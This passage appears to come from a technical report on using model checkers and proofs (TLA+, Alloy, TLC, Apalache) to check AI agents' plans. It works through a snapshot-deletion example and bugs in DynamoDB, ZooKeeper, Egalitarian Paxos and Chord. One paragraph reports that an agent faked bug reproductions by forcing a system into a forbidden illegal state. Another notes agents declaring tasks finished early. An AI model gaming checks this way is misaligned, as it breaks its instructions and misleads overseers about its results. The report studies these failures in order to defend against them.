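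The review also points out that five of the seven distributed systems are variations on consensus or leader election. These protocols have famous published specifications, so language models probably recite more often here than they would for a company's booking system. But a language model would also have fewer examples to draw on for the booking system, so it is hard to say which would be easier to specify.

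### Specula, an agent that tests its own drafts

The team's specialised agent, Specula, gets full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's tasks. It runs general coding agents in a loop (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Specula*). The agents read the code, documentation and bug reports, and propose invariants, each with evidence. They then draft the domain model, add logging to the real system, run it and compare the traces with the draft. If the traces don't match the draft, the agents repair the draft or the logging and try again.

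On their own, agents tend to repair a draft by making it too permissive. In a draft for Kudu, a database that uses Raft, one agent let a server overwrite the end of its log whenever a message from the leader arrived. This change matched the traces, but it allowed a delayed message to erase an entry that the servers had already committed. Specula caught the mistake because it ran the model checker after the repair and found a violated invariant. The correct repair overwrites only entries that conflict with the leader's.

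Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on five more systems, using the same four phases. The scores are percentages.

| Agent | Language model | Syntax | Running | Conformance | Invariants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specula | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 79 | 70 | 84 | 81 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 82 | 75 | 82 | 82 |
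| Specula | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 93 |
| Specula | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95 | 56 | 51 | 17 | 47 |

Giving Claude Code the standard TLA+ tools hardly helped, but Specula's loop raised the same language model's score from 81 to 100. Sonnet 4.6 with the loop also beat the stronger Opus 4.8 without it. This suggests that the language models knew TLA+ well enough and mainly lacked feedback from the real system. The loop only helps if the language model follows it, and Haiku 4.5 often declared the task finished too early.

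Specula's first drafts were still unreliable. It had to repair the domain model for all 48 systems it modeled and revise invariants for 36. Whenever the model checker found a violation in a repaired draft, Specula tried to reproduce it in the running software. About 48 percent of these violations were real bugs, while 49 percent came from faults in the domain model or its invariants. An agent that gets a counterexample to its plan should therefore consider that the domain model may be wrong, even if that model has already matched some traces.

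Agents can also fake this last test. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached the reproduction stage. In six cases the agent "reproduced" the bug by forcing the running system into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade. Opus 4.8 did not do this under the same instructions. This is another reason to run the final check somewhere the agent can't interfere with it.

### What a full score leaves untested

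The team that built Specula also built the benchmark, and Specula's loop repeatedly applies the two kinds of test that make up most of the score, so its perfect score is weaker evidence of accuracy than an independent result would be. The bugs it found are better evidence, because for each bug that was reproduced, the domain model had correctly predicted something about the real software. Specula found 249 bugs in the 48 systems, and developers have confirmed 68 of the 89 that the team reported. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler for at least five years.

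Traces can't test code that didn't run during the recording. In one benchmark run, an action for acquiring one kind of lock couldn't be tested because nothing in the trace had used that lock. The logs of an agent's database might have the same gap. A month of ordinary logs may contain no failed restores or simultaneous deletions, though these are when a clean-up is most likely to destroy the last good snapshot.

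The recorded states also omit some details. For some systems, the benchmark records only a log's length and the term (the numbered period of leadership) of its last entry. A server may have to inspect an entry in the middle of the log before accepting new ones, and this summary can't show whether the domain model describes that step correctly. The team relaxes such tests by hand, without a systematic policy.

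The invariant phase similarly covers only the properties on its list. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Specula does not formally guarantee that it has modelled everything relevant or found every property a system should satisfy.

Time is another obstacle. Specula took a median of 3.7 hours and $57 to check a system, including the search for bugs. Few people would wait that long before letting an agent delete one snapshot, but that time and money are easier to justify for a shared description of the database that many later tasks can use.

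### Starting from English

Agents often have to work from a written description, without any source code. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, and their review reports the best-known accuracy figures. Only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations from English into PDDL, a planning language, had the right meaning. The lower figure comes from *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark of planning problems from three simple domains, including block stacking. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 94.4 percent of the time but a correct description only 24.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so these figures are poor estimates of current models' accuracy. However, SysMoBench found the same kind of gap between valid and correct drafts two years later.

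Language models scored lower still in a newer TLA+ study, *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), which asked them to write specifications from English. At best, 26.6 percent of runs produced text that the parser accepted, and 8.6 percent passed TLC. According to AI4FM, the project behind the study, the tests covered 30 language models and 205 specifications, and larger language models were not reliably better. The low parsing rate is hard to reconcile with SysMoBench's near-perfect syntax scores. The studies used different language models and inputs, so the gap doesn't show that English is harder to formalise than code.

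Formalising a plan can also make judgements about it less accurate. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn English plans into state machines for NuSMV, another model checker. The language models also wrote each plan's goal as a formula in temporal logic, which describes how facts change over time. NuSMV then tested whether the plan reached the goal.

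With GPT-5, 6.9 percent of the outputs were unusable. NuSMV's verdict was right for 95.9 percent of the rest, or about 89 percent of all outputs. Some of GPT-5's state machines also passed without fully reflecting the plan. When asked directly whether each plan was valid, GPT-5 was right 99.6 percent of the time and took a third as long. So on these simple plans, the translation introduced more errors than the model checker removed. A formal model may still help with plans too complicated for a language model to judge directly, but this experiment didn't test any.

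### Alloy formulas and test cases

Language models have had less training on Alloy. In 2025, SysMoBench tested four of them on writing an Alloy specification of the spinlock. Only one wrote a valid specification, and it scored zero for running. The others used undeclared types or mixed incompatible language features.

Single formulas are much easier. In *On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Writing Alloy Formulas*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked two language models for 20 different formulas for each of 11 standard properties of graphs and relations, such as "no element is related to itself". They used Alloy's tool to look for any disagreement between each formula and a reference formula. DeepSeek R1 got 158 of its 220 formulas right and OpenAI's o3-mini got 107. Both found at least one correct formula for every property. Writing 20 versions is harder than an agent's usual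 job of writing one, but an agent wouldn't normally have a reference formula to check its work against.

Test cases can replace a reference formula. In Alloy, a test case describes one small situation and states whether a requirement allows it. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 requirements, including rules for a university's courses. When the prompt contained several examples, 96 percent of the cases were valid. Without examples, this fell to 46 percent, mostly because of syntax errors, so a few examples can make up for much of a language model's inexperience with Alloy.

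The researchers then ran the test cases against thousands of wrong specifications that students had written. The tests missed an average of 38 percent of the wrong specifications with one allowed and one forbidden situation per requirement, and about 6 percent with five of each. These averages cover only the requirements for which every test case was valid.

Most of the cases that contradicted the intended meaning came from one ambiguous rule, "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had, but the exercise meant professors who teach a course together. If an agent had written both the specification and the tests from that reading, the two would have agreed but both been wrong. To catch the mistake, the agent would have to show somebody an example, such as one professor enrolled in another's course, and ask whether the rule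 is meant to forbid it.

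## Checking the model within bounds

With two deleters and two verified snapshots, A and B, the snapshot invariant fails in four steps:

| Step | Action | Verified snapshots afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first deleter sees that B is verified and picks A | A, B |
| 2 | The second deleter sees that A is verified and picks B | A, B |
| 3 | The first deleter deletes A | B |
| 4 | The second deleter deletes B | none |

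Both deleters follow the rule throughout. Alloy, TLC and a newer TLA+ checker called Apalache can all find this counterexample, but they search differently, so "no counterexample found" means something different for each.

### How Alloy uses a SAT solver

To check the Alloy version, the user writes a command with a scope:

```alloy
check SomeVerified for 2 but 1..5 steps
```

This allows at most two snapshots, two deleters and five successive states, which leaves room for four actions. Alloy then does the following:

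1. It replaces the sets and relations with true/false variables. In each state, two variables record which snapshots are present, two record which are verified, and four record which deleter has picked which snapshot. Five states need 40 variables, plus a few for how many objects exist.
2. It translates the constraints into formulas over those variables. Let v(A, i) mean that A is verified in state i. The condition for picking A, that another verified snapshot exists, becomes simply v(B, i). Verifying A requires v(A, i) to be false and v(A, i+1) to be true, with the other snapshot and the picks unchanged. Between each state and the next, the formula for at least one action must hold.
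3. It adds the opposite of the property, which is that v(A, i) and v(B, i) are both false in some state.
4. It adds constraints that rule out most duplicates. Swapping the names A and B in the table above gives an equivalent counterexample, so the solver needs to consider only one of the two.
5. It passes the whole formula to the SAT solver and translates any solution back into a run of the system.

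Forty Boolean variables have about a trillion combinations. *Alloy* gives the example of a very small design with five relations, each linking up to five objects to five others. This design has about 10³⁷ possible states, and checking a billion of them per second would take many times the age of the universe. A SAT solver can usually check the design by examining a tiny part of that space.

A 2003 talk by Jackson and colleagues, also titled *Alloy*, describes the method as free of false alarms but unable to prove anything. Every counterexample is a genuine run of the domain model, though perhaps not of the real database. A pass does not rule out a counterexample that needs a third snapshot or a sixth state.

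### How TLC enumerates states

TLC needs a concrete value for each constant, such as `Snapshot = {A, B}` and `Deleter = {d1}`. It then generates the reachable states one at a time. *TLC Model Checker* explains that TLC keeps a queue of states it has yet to explore and a set of fingerprints (short numerical hashes) of the states it has found.

With two snapshots and one deleter, there are five starting states, because at least one snapshot must be verified and the deleter has picked nothing. TLC tests the invariant in each. From the state where both snapshots are verified, the deleter can pick A or B, which gives two new states. If A is verified and B is not, the deleter can pick B, which gives another new state, and the reverse case gives one more, for a total of nine. Every further action leads back to one of these nine states, so the queue empties and the search ends.

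An empty queue is a stronger result than Alloy's pass because it covers runs of any length, but it still applies only to two snapshots and one deleter. Yu, Manolios and Lamport accordingly introduced TLC in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* as a tool for debugging a specification by checking a finite version of it. Engineers had already used it to find errors in a design for a Compaq multiprocessor.

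If the user adds a second deleter, TLC reports the four-step counterexample. It explores all states one step from the start, then all states two steps away, and so on, so the first violation it finds is one of the shortest. Two different states can share a fingerprint, in which case TLC skips one of them. With 64-bit fingerprints, the chance of at least one such collision among a billion states is about 3 percent.

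### How Apalache limits the number of steps

Apalache also needs fixed constants, but it doesn't list the states. According to *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic*, it translates the specification's steps into constraints for an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to other kinds of data, such as integers. To look for a violation after k steps, it asks the solver for states s₀ to sₖ that satisfy

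Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬SomeVerified(sₖ)

It tries k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to a limit the user sets. For two deleters, the check passes with a limit of three steps and produces the counterexample with a limit of four. According to the paper, Apalache outperforms TLC on examples with large state spaces.

| Checker | What the user limits | What a completed search with no counterexample establishes for an invariant |
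|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Objects and steps | It holds in every run with up to that many objects and steps |
| TLC | Objects, through the constants | It holds in every reachable state for those constants, after any number of steps |
| Apalache | Objects, through the constants, and steps | It holds in every run of up to that many steps for those constants |

If TLC runs out of time before its queue empties, the result covers only the states it reached.

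The 2003 *Alloy* talk describes how to check whether a limit on steps is high enough. The user searches for a run longer than the limit in which no state repeats. If there is none, every longer run repeats a state, and cutting out the steps between the repeats gives a shorter run to the same final state. With two snapshots and one deleter, the longest run without a repeat has six steps, so a limit of six covers every reachable state. A limit found this way can be higher than necessary. In this case, TLC's search reached all nine states within one step of a starting state.

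### Loops and liveness

`SomeVerified` is a safety property, so a finite run can violate it. Only an infinite run can violate a liveness property, such as the requirement that the owner eventually gets a second verified snapshot, because after any finite wait the snapshot might still appear. When the number of states is finite, a checker can look for a run that enters a loop and repeats it forever without the required event.

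Suppose A is verified, B is absent, and the owner wants two verified snapshots to exist eventually. Without a fairness condition, this property fails because nothing has to happen. It still fails with *weak fairness* for copying and verifying, which means that each action must eventually happen if it stays possible. The system can copy B, and a deleter can pick B and delete it before anyone verifies it. If these three steps repeat forever, weak fairness never forces verification, because each deletion makes verifying B impossible again. A real clean-up job could easily behave like this, and checking `SomeVerified` would not reveal it.

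TLC looks for such loops in the complete graph of reachable states. Alloy finds only those that fit within its limit on steps, so longer loops remain untested even when a liveness check passes in Alloy.

### Why one deleter is safe, and how to repair two

TLC can confirm that one deleter is safe with two, three or ten snapshots, but such checks will never cover every number of snapshots. One way to cover them all is to use an *inductive invariant*, a statement that holds at the start and that every action preserves, whatever state the action begins in.

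`SomeVerified` is not inductive by itself. Imagine that A is the only verified snapshot and the deleter has already picked it. The invariant holds in that state, but the next deletion breaks it. No run with one deleter ever gets there, and a stronger statement has to rule it out:

```tla
Safe == /\ SomeVerified
        /\ \A d \in Deleter : picked[d] # None =>
             \E t \in Snapshot \ {picked[d]} : status[t] = "verified"
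```

The second part requires that whenever a deleter has picked a snapshot, a different one is verified. It holds at the start because no deleter has picked a snapshot. Copying affects only absent snapshots, and verifying only adds to the verified ones, so neither can break it. A deleter can pick a snapshot only if another is verified, which is what `Safe` requires. When the only deleter deletes its pick, that other snapshot remains and the pick is cleared. `Safe` therefore holds in every reachable state, for any number of snapshots.

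With two deleters, the argument breaks down at deletion because the first deleter may remove the snapshot the second relies on. In the four-step counterexample, `Safe` fails after step 3, when a verified snapshot still exists.

A checker can help with this kind of proof. If Apalache starts from every state that satisfies `Safe` and finds no violation of `Safe` one step later, the limit on steps no longer matters, but the limit on snapshots still does unless someone proves the general case.

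The repair is to replace `Pick` and `Delete` with one indivisible action:

```tla
CheckAndDelete(s) ==
  /\ status[s] # "absent"
  /\ \E t \in Snapshot \ {s} : status[t] = "verified"
  /\ status' = [status EXCEPT ![s] = "absent"]
  /\ UNCHANGED picked
```

Every deletion now leaves a verified snapshot behind, so `SomeVerified` is inductive for any number of snapshots and deleters. A second check just before each deletion would not be enough if it were still a separate step, because another deleter could act in between.

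### How quickly the search grows

Each snapshot has one of three statuses, and each deleter has picked either nothing or one of the n snapshots. With k deleters, the original specification therefore has at most 3ⁿ × (n + 1)ᵏ states.

| Snapshots (n) | Deleters (k) | Upper bound on states |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 2 | 81 |
| 5 | 3 | 52,488 |
| 10 | 4 | 864,536,409 |

Only some of these states are reachable, such as nine of the 27 in the first row. Treating A and B as interchangeable reduces the nine to five. The repaired specification takes much less computation to check because it no longer tracks picks. Ten snapshots then give at most 59,049 states, however many deleters there are.

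For this rule, which bound the user raises matters far more than how high. The rule is safe with one deleter and any number of snapshots, but it fails with two deleters and two snapshots. An agent that used all its time checking ten snapshots with one deleter would get a pass for a rule that fails in four steps with two deleters, so the overseer needs to see the bounds as well as the result.

### Passes that test nothing

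Suppose the agent mistakenly omits the `Copy` action and starts the database with a single verified snapshot. No deleter can find a different verified snapshot, so none picks a snapshot and nothing is deleted. `SomeVerified` therefore holds, even with two deleters and the faulty rule.

TLC would probably reveal the problem in this example, because by default it reports an error when it reaches a state where no action is possible. But engineers often turn that check off for systems that are allowed to finish, and the check would also find no error if a single unrelated action were always possible. The Alloy version gives no warning because `idle` is always possible.

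It helps to ask the checker for something that ought to be possible. In Alloy, the user can request a run that contains a deletion:

```alloy
run { eventually (some d: Deleter | delete[d]) } for 2 but 1..5 steps
```

For the original specification, Alloy produces such a run. With `copy` missing and only one snapshot at the start, it reports that none exists. In TLA+, the user can state that deletion never happens and expect TLC to find a counterexample:

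```tla
NeverDeletes == [][\A d \in Deleter : ~Delete(d)]_<<status, picked>>
```

If `NeverDeletes` passes, the earlier pass for `SomeVerified` was empty.

In Alloy, constraints can also contradict one another, in which case no run exists and every assertion passes. The 2003 *Alloy* talk calls overconstraint "the dark side of declarative models" and mentions a prototype that highlights the contradicting formulas. An agent's check should request at least one run for each kind of tool call in its plan, and people should lock these requests along with the properties.

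### The small scope hypothesis

The case for small bounds rests largely on the *small scope hypothesis*, which holds that most bugs have small counterexamples. *Alloy* reports that many case studies have confirmed it. In these studies, researchers ran an analysis in several scopes and found afterwards that a small one would have caught every bug they had discovered. This evidence is useful, but it excludes bugs that would have appeared only in scopes they didn't try.

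In 2002, Andoni and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by planting faults in Java programs. *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, by Marinov, Andoni and colleagues, describes this work more fully. The researchers used ten data structures, including search trees, heaps and hash sets. For each, a tool produced between 205 and 297 altered versions by making small edits, such as swapping one variable for another or changing `<` to `<=`. A second tool generated every valid input up to a chosen size, and the researchers counted how many altered versions gave a different result from the original.

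Tests using inputs with at most five to seven elements detected between 89 and 99.6 percent of the altered versions, depending on the data structure. The Fibonacci heap had the lowest score, but all of its undetected versions that the researchers inspected behaved exactly like the original.

One of the faults shows how a bound can be slightly too small. The fault was an edit that stopped a loop in the search tree's code from advancing. Trees with up to four nodes together exercise every line of the code, but each goes through the loop at most once, so the edit has no effect. A tree with five nodes needs a second pass, and the faulty version then runs forever.

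Marinov and colleagues also compared exhaustive testing at one input size with the same number of random inputs from the next size up. Exhaustive testing caught more faults for five of the data structures, the same number for three and fewer for two.

Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment with a family of logic programs in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, and found that a small scope was often enough to catch every faulty version. They also proved that, even for a simple class of these programs, no algorithm can decide in general whether passing every test up to a given size means the program is correct. A proof for a particular design, such as the argument for `Safe`, is still possible, but otherwise choosing a scope takes judgement.

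These experiments used small, artificial faults in programs that handle one request at a time. They provide weaker evidence about concurrent systems, where a bug may involve only a few objects but need a long sequence of steps to appear.

### A 35-step bug at Amazon

*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* describes a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that appeared only in long runs. The engineer who designed the database's replication had already tested the code with simulated network faults, run it under heavy load and written detailed informal proofs. The engineer then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker TLC, running on ten machines, found that a sequence of failures and recovery steps could lose data. The shortest run that showed the bug had 35 steps, so a check limited to 20 steps would have missed it.

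Another Amazon algorithm had a bug that surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer with two weeks' experience of TLA+ specified the algorithm, and TLC found the bug in seconds. The team had already designed and reviewed a fix, but TLC showed that the problem could still occur in another way. A stronger fix passed the TLC check. In a third case, two engineers independently wrote quite different specifications of one algorithm and found the same bug, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on one author's style.

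Engineers who were promoting TLA+ within the company wrote the article, and it doesn't compare the method's results with what the same effort spent on other techniques would have achieved. Still, the model checker found several bugs that design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing had missed. Amazon has since widened its use of such methods. P's *Case Studies* lists teams behind Amazon's storage, database and computing services as users of P, a language for describing systems as state machines that send each other messages.

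### How detail decides which bugs are visible

The bounds matter only if the domain model can express the bug. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's automated handling of internet addresses caused a DynamoDB outage that disrupted many companies' services for most of a day. Murat Demirbas reconstructs the fault in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). In the model, one process issues numbered address plans, and several workers each receive a plan, apply it and delete plans that are too old. The invariant is that no worker deletes the plan in use.

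Demirbas had ChatGPT translate an existing model of the fault into TLA+. The translation treated receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up as a single action, so no worker could interrupt another and the bug couldn't occur. The checker found the bug once Demirbas split the action into three. In its counterexample, a slow worker receives a plan and stalls while a faster one applies newer plans. The slow worker then applies its outdated plan over the newest one, and the fast worker's clean-up deletes the outdated plan for being too old. The snapshot counterexample works in much the same way.

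*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more systematic comparison, starting from the official TLA+ specification of the ZooKeeper coordination service. When a server follows a new leader, it records the new leadership period, saves the leader's data to its own log and sends an acknowledgement. The specification treats these steps as one action, but the code performs them in separate stages, with a different thread saving the data, and the server can crash between any two of them.

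Adding these stages makes the state space larger, and the official specification was already too big for TLC to finish checking in ten days with three servers and a few failures. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added detail to the part that copies data between servers and removed detail from leader election, where they merged eight actions into one. The merged action still makes every change that can affect the copying part, directly or indirectly. They sketch a proof that the copying part behaves as it would with the full description of the election.

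TLC checked five versions on the same ZooKeeper release, with three servers and up to two transactions, two crashes and two network splits. It stopped at the first violation or after 24 hours.

| Leader election | Copying data between servers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full | One action | No violation in 24 hours, search unfinished |
| Merged | One action | No violation, search finished in 12 minutes |
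| Merged | Separate stages | Violation after 75 seconds |
| Merged | Separate stages and threads | Violation after 11 seconds |
| Full | Separate stages and threads | Violation after 8.5 hours |

The second row should worry an overseer most, because TLC finished the search and found every reachable state safe although the software could lose data. A reader could not tell from that result that a different description of the same system, checked within the same bounds, fails in seconds.

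On a later release, the method found six severe bugs, four of them previously unknown. Two lost data, one left servers with inconsistent data, and three prevented servers from catching up. Five of the six could not be found without the extra detail. All six needed only three servers and took less than two minutes to find, and the shortest runs that exposed them had 12 to 21 steps. This fits the small scope hypothesis well. In one data-loss bug, a server records the new leadership period but crashes before saving the matching data. It later becomes leader because its record looks up to date, and it then makes the other servers discard transactions they had already committed.

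Ouyang and colleagues' rule is that one action may contain a stretch of code that reads something from outside, computes privately and then writes a result. Their example is a thread that receives a message and puts another in a queue. The rule needs care with shared data, because applying it literally to the snapshots would merge checking and deleting into one action and hide the mistake.

They also used the detailed specification to check four fixes developers had proposed for the ZooKeeper bugs. TLC found a violation in each one within five minutes. The fix that finally passed has each server save the leader's data before it records the new leadership period, so a crash between the two steps can no longer make a server look more up to date than it is.

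## Errors that remain after a check passes

A check can miss an error that appears only with more objects or steps than the checker searched, or one that involves something the domain model or its properties leave out. More computing time can expose an error outside the search bounds, but not one that the specification cannot express.

### Egalitarian Paxos

Many services keep copies of their data on several servers, called replicas, which must run clients' commands in compatible orders. Most protocols for this rely on one replica as a leader, but Egalitarian Paxos, published in 2013, has no leader. Its replicas agree on each command's *dependencies*, the other commands that must run before it.

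If a replica seems to have failed partway through a command, another takes over the command by starting a new numbered attempt, called a *ballot*. It queries a majority of the replicas for the dependencies they have accepted and the ballot in which they accepted them, then continues with the dependencies from the highest ballot. For this to be safe, each replica must store both the latest ballot it has joined and the latest ballot in which it accepted dependencies. *On the correctness of Egalitarian Paxos* (Sutra, 2019) showed that the protocol's TLA+ specification and its published code both store only one ballot number. A replica that accepted dependencies in ballot 1 and later merely joined ballot 3 therefore appears to have accepted them in ballot 3.

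Sutra's counterexample has three replicas and two commands, X and Y. The table shows the dependencies of Y that each replica has accepted and the ballot number it stores with them.

| After step | Replica 1 | Replica 2 | Replica 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | nothing accepted | nothing accepted | X, ballot 1 |
| 15 | no dependencies, ballot 2 | no dependencies, ballot 2 | X, ballot 1 |
| 17 | no dependencies, ballot 2 | no dependencies, ballot 2 | X, ballot 3 |
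| 24 | X, ballot 4 (final) | no dependencies, ballot 2 (final) | X, ballot 4 |

Replica 3 takes over Y in ballot 1 and accepts that Y must wait for X, but gets no further. Replicas 1 and 2 then accept in ballot 2 that Y has no dependencies, which should be final because they are two of the three replicas. But Replica 1 starts ballot 3, and when Replica 3 joins, it changes the ballot number stored with its old answer from 1 to 3. That answer then appears to be the newest when Replica 1 starts ballot 4, so Replica 1 adopts it. Replica 1 now makes Y wait for X and Replica 2 does not, so their copies of the data can diverge.

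This instance fits the small scope hypothesis because it has few objects, and three replicas are the fewest that can survive a failure. But the violation takes many steps to reach. At almost any point, several replicas can answer a message or start a new ballot, and each choice leads to more choices. Even with only five possible actions at every step, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁶ sequences of 24 steps. Many of those would pass through the same states, but TLC searches outward from the start, so it would have to explore nearly every state closer than this violation before reaching it. According to Sutra, there were too many states for TLC to explore in a reasonable time. A report of "checked with three replicas and two commands" would therefore mislead an overseer unless it also stated whether the search had finished.

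Sutra's argument starts from other consensus protocols, all of which need both numbers. To confirm the run, Sutra added a counter to the specification that permits only the listed actions, in order. TLC then had a single path to follow and could verify that every step was legal. Finding a long run by search may be infeasible even when confirming a suggested one takes little computation. A second language model could therefore help an overseer by proposing dangerous runs for the checker to replay. Bad suggestions would do little harm, because the checker would reject them.

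By 2025, other researchers had cited the protocol more than 500 times and built several others on it. Ryabinin, Gotsman and Sutra (2025) explain in *Making Democracy Work* that adding a second number easily fixes the simple version of the protocol but not the full one, where taking over a command is much more complicated. They also found a new bug that can leave this take-over procedure stuck forever. The original TLA+ specification left out part of the procedure, and the search could not go deep enough. Conformance checking would not have exposed the ballot mistake, because the specification and the code agreed.

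### Faults in specifications that engineers had already checked

Cheng and colleagues collected 95 TLA+ specifications of real systems and protocols for TLAPS-Bench, their set of proof tasks. Engineers had already model-checked most of them extensively. The researchers still found 46 issues while preparing the tasks, 35 of which now have fixes.

One such error was in a specification of MongoDB's transactions. The database is meant to provide *snapshot isolation*, meaning each transaction sees the data as it stood at one moment. Clients reach the database through routers, and the specification let one transaction start at two routers that had chosen different moments. The engineers' TLC check missed this violation because its configuration had only one router, and the violation requires two. An AI agent found it.

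Another violation needed a long run. SlateDB, a storage system, has a write-ahead log, in which a writer records each change before applying it. A writer that starts up reads the log to recover earlier changes, and it adds a marker called a *fence* to shut out older writers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trying to prove that recovery never loses a change when it returned a counterexample with 58 steps. In outline:

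1. A writer chooses position 2 in the log for its fence but stalls before writing it. Meanwhile, an older writer records changes at positions 2 and 3.
2. A newer writer starts reading the log and pauses just before position 2.
3. A still newer writer saves a summary of the whole log, after which a clean-up process deletes the change at position 2.
4. The stalled writer resumes and puts its fence in the empty position.
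5. The paused writer resumes, skips the fence at position 2 and reads position 3. It starts work without the change that used to be at position 2.

Cheng and colleagues repaired the specification by requiring a writer to check, after reading the log, whether a newer writer has taken over. GPT-6 Astra then proved all four required properties.

Higher bounds would not have exposed some other faults. The MongoDB specification also omitted five of its 25 variables from the list at the end of its main formula. In the snapshot example, this would be like writing `picked` instead of `<<status, picked>>` in `Spec`. The formula would then allow a snapshot's status to change even when no action took place. TLC generates steps from `Next`, so it would never check such a change. In Walgit, another write-ahead log, two branches of a rule could apply at once. TLA+ doesn't specify which one applies, but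 TLC takes the first by default. When the researchers reordered the branches, TLC found that recovery could omit committed data. Even a finished search therefore covers only TLC's interpretation of the specification.

The etcd Raft specification contained an incorrect property. Raft requires that once the servers commit a log entry, every leader of a later term has that entry. The formula instead required this of every leader after the term in which a server created the entry, which may be much earlier. An agent found a 47-step run that broke the formula although the protocol had behaved correctly. If nobody had looked closely at that run, the natural response would have been to change the design, even though it was sound.

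### Whether proof can replace bounded checking

A proof can cover cases beyond a check's bounds, as the argument for `Safe` did for any number of snapshots with one deleter. TLAPS, the proof system for TLA+, accepts a proof only if it can verify every step, and an accepted proof covers runs of any length. Producing such a proof, or discovering why none existed, would have settled the Egalitarian Paxos question.

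Cheng and colleagues tested OpenAI's agents on 70 properties from 12 specifications and gave each configuration three attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol proved the most properties, 31 (44.3 percent), and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Sol's three rounds cost $329 and took about 99 hours of agent time. The sample is hard by design because the researchers retire tasks that the best agents can already solve. Those agents can prove most of the 195 properties outside the sample, so the share they can prove of all 265 is much higher.

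The unproved properties include many that an overseer would care about most. For etcd Raft, Sol proved that two servers never lead in the same term, but not that committed entries survive. It proved none of the 18 ZooKeeper properties, though GPT-6 Astra proved three about leadership. No agent proved snapshot isolation for MongoDB, even after the repair. Sol did prove all 15 properties of FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' local copies of memory consistent, including eight about requests and messages that must eventually complete.

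Across all language models and settings, about 70 percent of the failed attempts were incomplete proofs. The agents could not find an inductive invariant strong enough to imply the property, or they proved useful intermediate results but could not connect them to the property. In another 26 percent, the agents handed the entire property to an automatic prover without breaking it down. Syntax errors and verification time-outs together made up less than 3 percent, so the agents rarely failed because they didn't know TLA+.

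One of these attempts concerned a database protocol that should give the same results as running its transactions one after another. GPT-6 Astra wrote a candidate invariant and proved that it holds at the start and implies the property. It could not prove that every action preserves the invariant, so it had TLC test the invariant on simulated runs of a small instance, which is again bounded checking, and only on a sample of runs. In an attempt at a hash table, all 50 of the agent's intermediate results passed, but the argument for one main property worked only when no two entries competed for the same place. An overseer shouldn't take a long file of verified intermediate results as a sign that the property holds.

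Proof is more realistic for the small domain models that an agent would write for a single task. Most of the retired specifications have fewer than 250 lines, while the 12 in the test have between 356 and 1,840. Length is only a rough guide, since agents proved a property of a 1,567-line specification of one of TLC's own components but failed to prove a progress property of a 361-line one. The snapshot specification has only a few dozen lines and a short inductive invariant, so an overseer could reasonably ask for a proof of it. A company could pay for a harder proof of a description that many tasks reuse.

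A proof may also hold only within certain bounds or under particular settings. For example, a proof that a program never crashes might cover only inputs up to a set size. Cheng and colleagues turned the options in MongoDB's TLC configuration into assumptions, so even a complete proof would not cover a database with other options. An overseer therefore needs to read the exact statement the agent proved.

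### Chord and the missing failures

A deeper search or a proof will not help if the dangerous action is missing from the domain model. Chord, a protocol presented in 2001, lets many computers share storage without a central server. Each member has a number and points to its *successor*, the member with the next higher number. The highest points back to the lowest, so the members form a ring, and a computer finds data by following the pointers. Each member also keeps a backup pointer to its successor's successor. Members regularly exchange information to repair the ring after others join or fail.

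Two of the Chord papers list "provable correctness" among the protocol's main features. *Lightweight Modeling in Promela/Spin and Alloy* (Zave, 2010) reports that the only proof was informal, with ill-defined terms and unstated assumptions, and covered members joining and updating their pointers, but not failures. Zave then wrote an Alloy model of about 100 lines that includes failures. *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord* (Zave, 2012) reports that none of the seven properties claimed as invariants always holds, even under the Chord papers' own failure assumptions. The protocol can recover from violations of three of them, but if any of the other four is violated, the ring may stay broken forever.

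One of the permanent failures can occur in a network that starts with two members. Members 25 and 60 point to each other, so each one's backup pointer leads back to itself. Member 31 joins between 25 and 60, and member 19 joins after 60. The old members adopt the newcomers as successors but do not immediately refresh their backup pointers. If both newcomers fail before that refresh, 25 and 60 fall back on the old pointers, and each points to itself. The network is then split into two rings of one member each, and the protocol never reconnects them.

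Zave proved, with Alloy's help, that the Chord protocol repairs itself when there are no failures. An agent could mistakenly rely on a similar proof by showing that its clean-up is safe in a domain model where disks never fail and tool calls never time out. The proof would be correct, but it would not show that the clean-up is safe when a disk fails or a tool call times out.

Search depth was a problem here too, because a typical counterexample had 20 events and Alloy at the time could search only runs of fewer than five. Zave found these counterexamples by working backwards from a violation, then confirmed them with Alloy.

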